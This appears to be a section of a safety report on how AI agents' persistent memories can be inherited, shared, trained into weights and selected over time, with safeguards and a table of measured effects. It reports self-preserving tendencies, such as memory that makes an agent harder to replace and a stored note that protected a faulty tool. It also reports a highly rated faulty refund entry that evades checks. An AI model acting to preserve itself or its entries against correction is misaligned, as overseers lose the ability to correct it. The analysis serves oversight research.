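An agent that improves its memory is learning, which is different from selection among agents. If a thousand customers each have an assistant, every assistant can learn from its own work while all thousand stay in use. Selection begins when people keep some assistants and drop others because of what those assistants have learned, or copy the more successful memories.

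Karten and colleagues loaded the prompt, helpers, skills and memory from a successful run into new games. In Pokémon Red, agents that inherited these and kept editing them reached every milestone in fewer button presses than agents that started from scratch. This was breeder selection on a whole memory, since the researchers chose a successful run to copy.

Agents can also share one memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with tools for saving lessons for "future agents", correcting earlier lessons and reporting which ones were relevant. A lesson can then reach every agent without anyone copying it. Sharing also speeds up selection. A thousand agents that each do ten tasks a day together finish 100 tasks in under 15 minutes, which is enough for the 2.7-fold growth in the earlier example.

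Training can carry a memory's effects into a model's weights. *Prime Agent* notes that the records of an agent's work can serve as training data for later models. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes SKILL0, a method that collects skills outside a model and then trains them into it. Karten and colleagues trained open Gemma 4 models on games the models had played with a changing memory. After every 256 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied better moves for low-scoring passages, and the Gemma model learned from the corrected record. Once a lesson is in the weights, deleting the memory entry no longer removes it, and every copy of the model may inherit it.

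In their letter, Rana and Singh cite *Continual Harness* as a sign that regulators urgently need to assess whether deployed systems can evolve. They also propose lineage records, and Wang and colleagues' logs are a small working example. The logs list which stored rules were in the prompt during each task, and they retain a rule's identity after the agent deletes it.

A memory may also make its agent harder to replace. A user who has spent a year correcting an assistant loses that work by switching to another, so the memory as a whole helps to preserve the agent even if no single entry preserves itself. This advantage is smaller if the user can transfer the entries to the new assistant.

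### Resets, edits and limits on space

A full reset ends every lineage in a memory, except for copies in other agents and effects already trained into a model. Expiry at the end of a session does the same on a smaller scale. Users can delete an entry they dislike, but only if they look for it, and the agent may infer it again from its records.

Other safeguards test how changes to a memory affect the agent's work. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) evaluates whether an agent keeps its earlier abilities as updates accumulate. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) has agents revise the entries they retrieved based on how the task went, because an overgeneralised lesson can otherwise persist and mislead them. Neither safeguard would necessarily remove the refund entry, which had received a high rating, because a check helps only if it measures something the faulty entry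 does badly.

A limit on memory size increases competition between records. When Xiong and colleagues capped the hospital agent's memory at 100 records and removed the least useful ones to make room, the agent still did better than one whose 100 records never changed.

A change in the agent's work can also change whether a record is worth keeping. The same researchers sorted the hospital questions into three groups by content and presented the groups one after another. In this setup, deleting records based on usefulness alone worked less well than also deleting records the agent had stopped retrieving.

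### Readings for persistent memory

| Reading | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | For the hospital agent, about 1.25 standard deviations in correctness when a strict filter chose what to store. Deletion added about 1.2 for retrieval frequency or 0.4 for usefulness. No figures for consumer products. | Estimated in experiments; unknown in deployment |
| Speed | As little as one task between an entry and its first descendant. In one simulation, behaviour changed sharply within ten rounds. Calendar time depends on how many tasks the agent does and whether it shares its memory. | Measured in experiments; unknown in deployment |
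| Heritability | Up to 0.55 for whether a stored rule goes with failure, in the highest of six settings. Agents follow stored outputs more closely when tasks are more alike. | Estimated from an association; unknown in deployment |
| Traits favoured | Frequent matching, good measured results and ease of imitation, depending on the deletion rule. Refunds that earned high ratings in one simulation. A note that protected a faulty tool is the nearest case to a self-preserving entry. | Measured for deletion rules; unknown for self-preserving wording |
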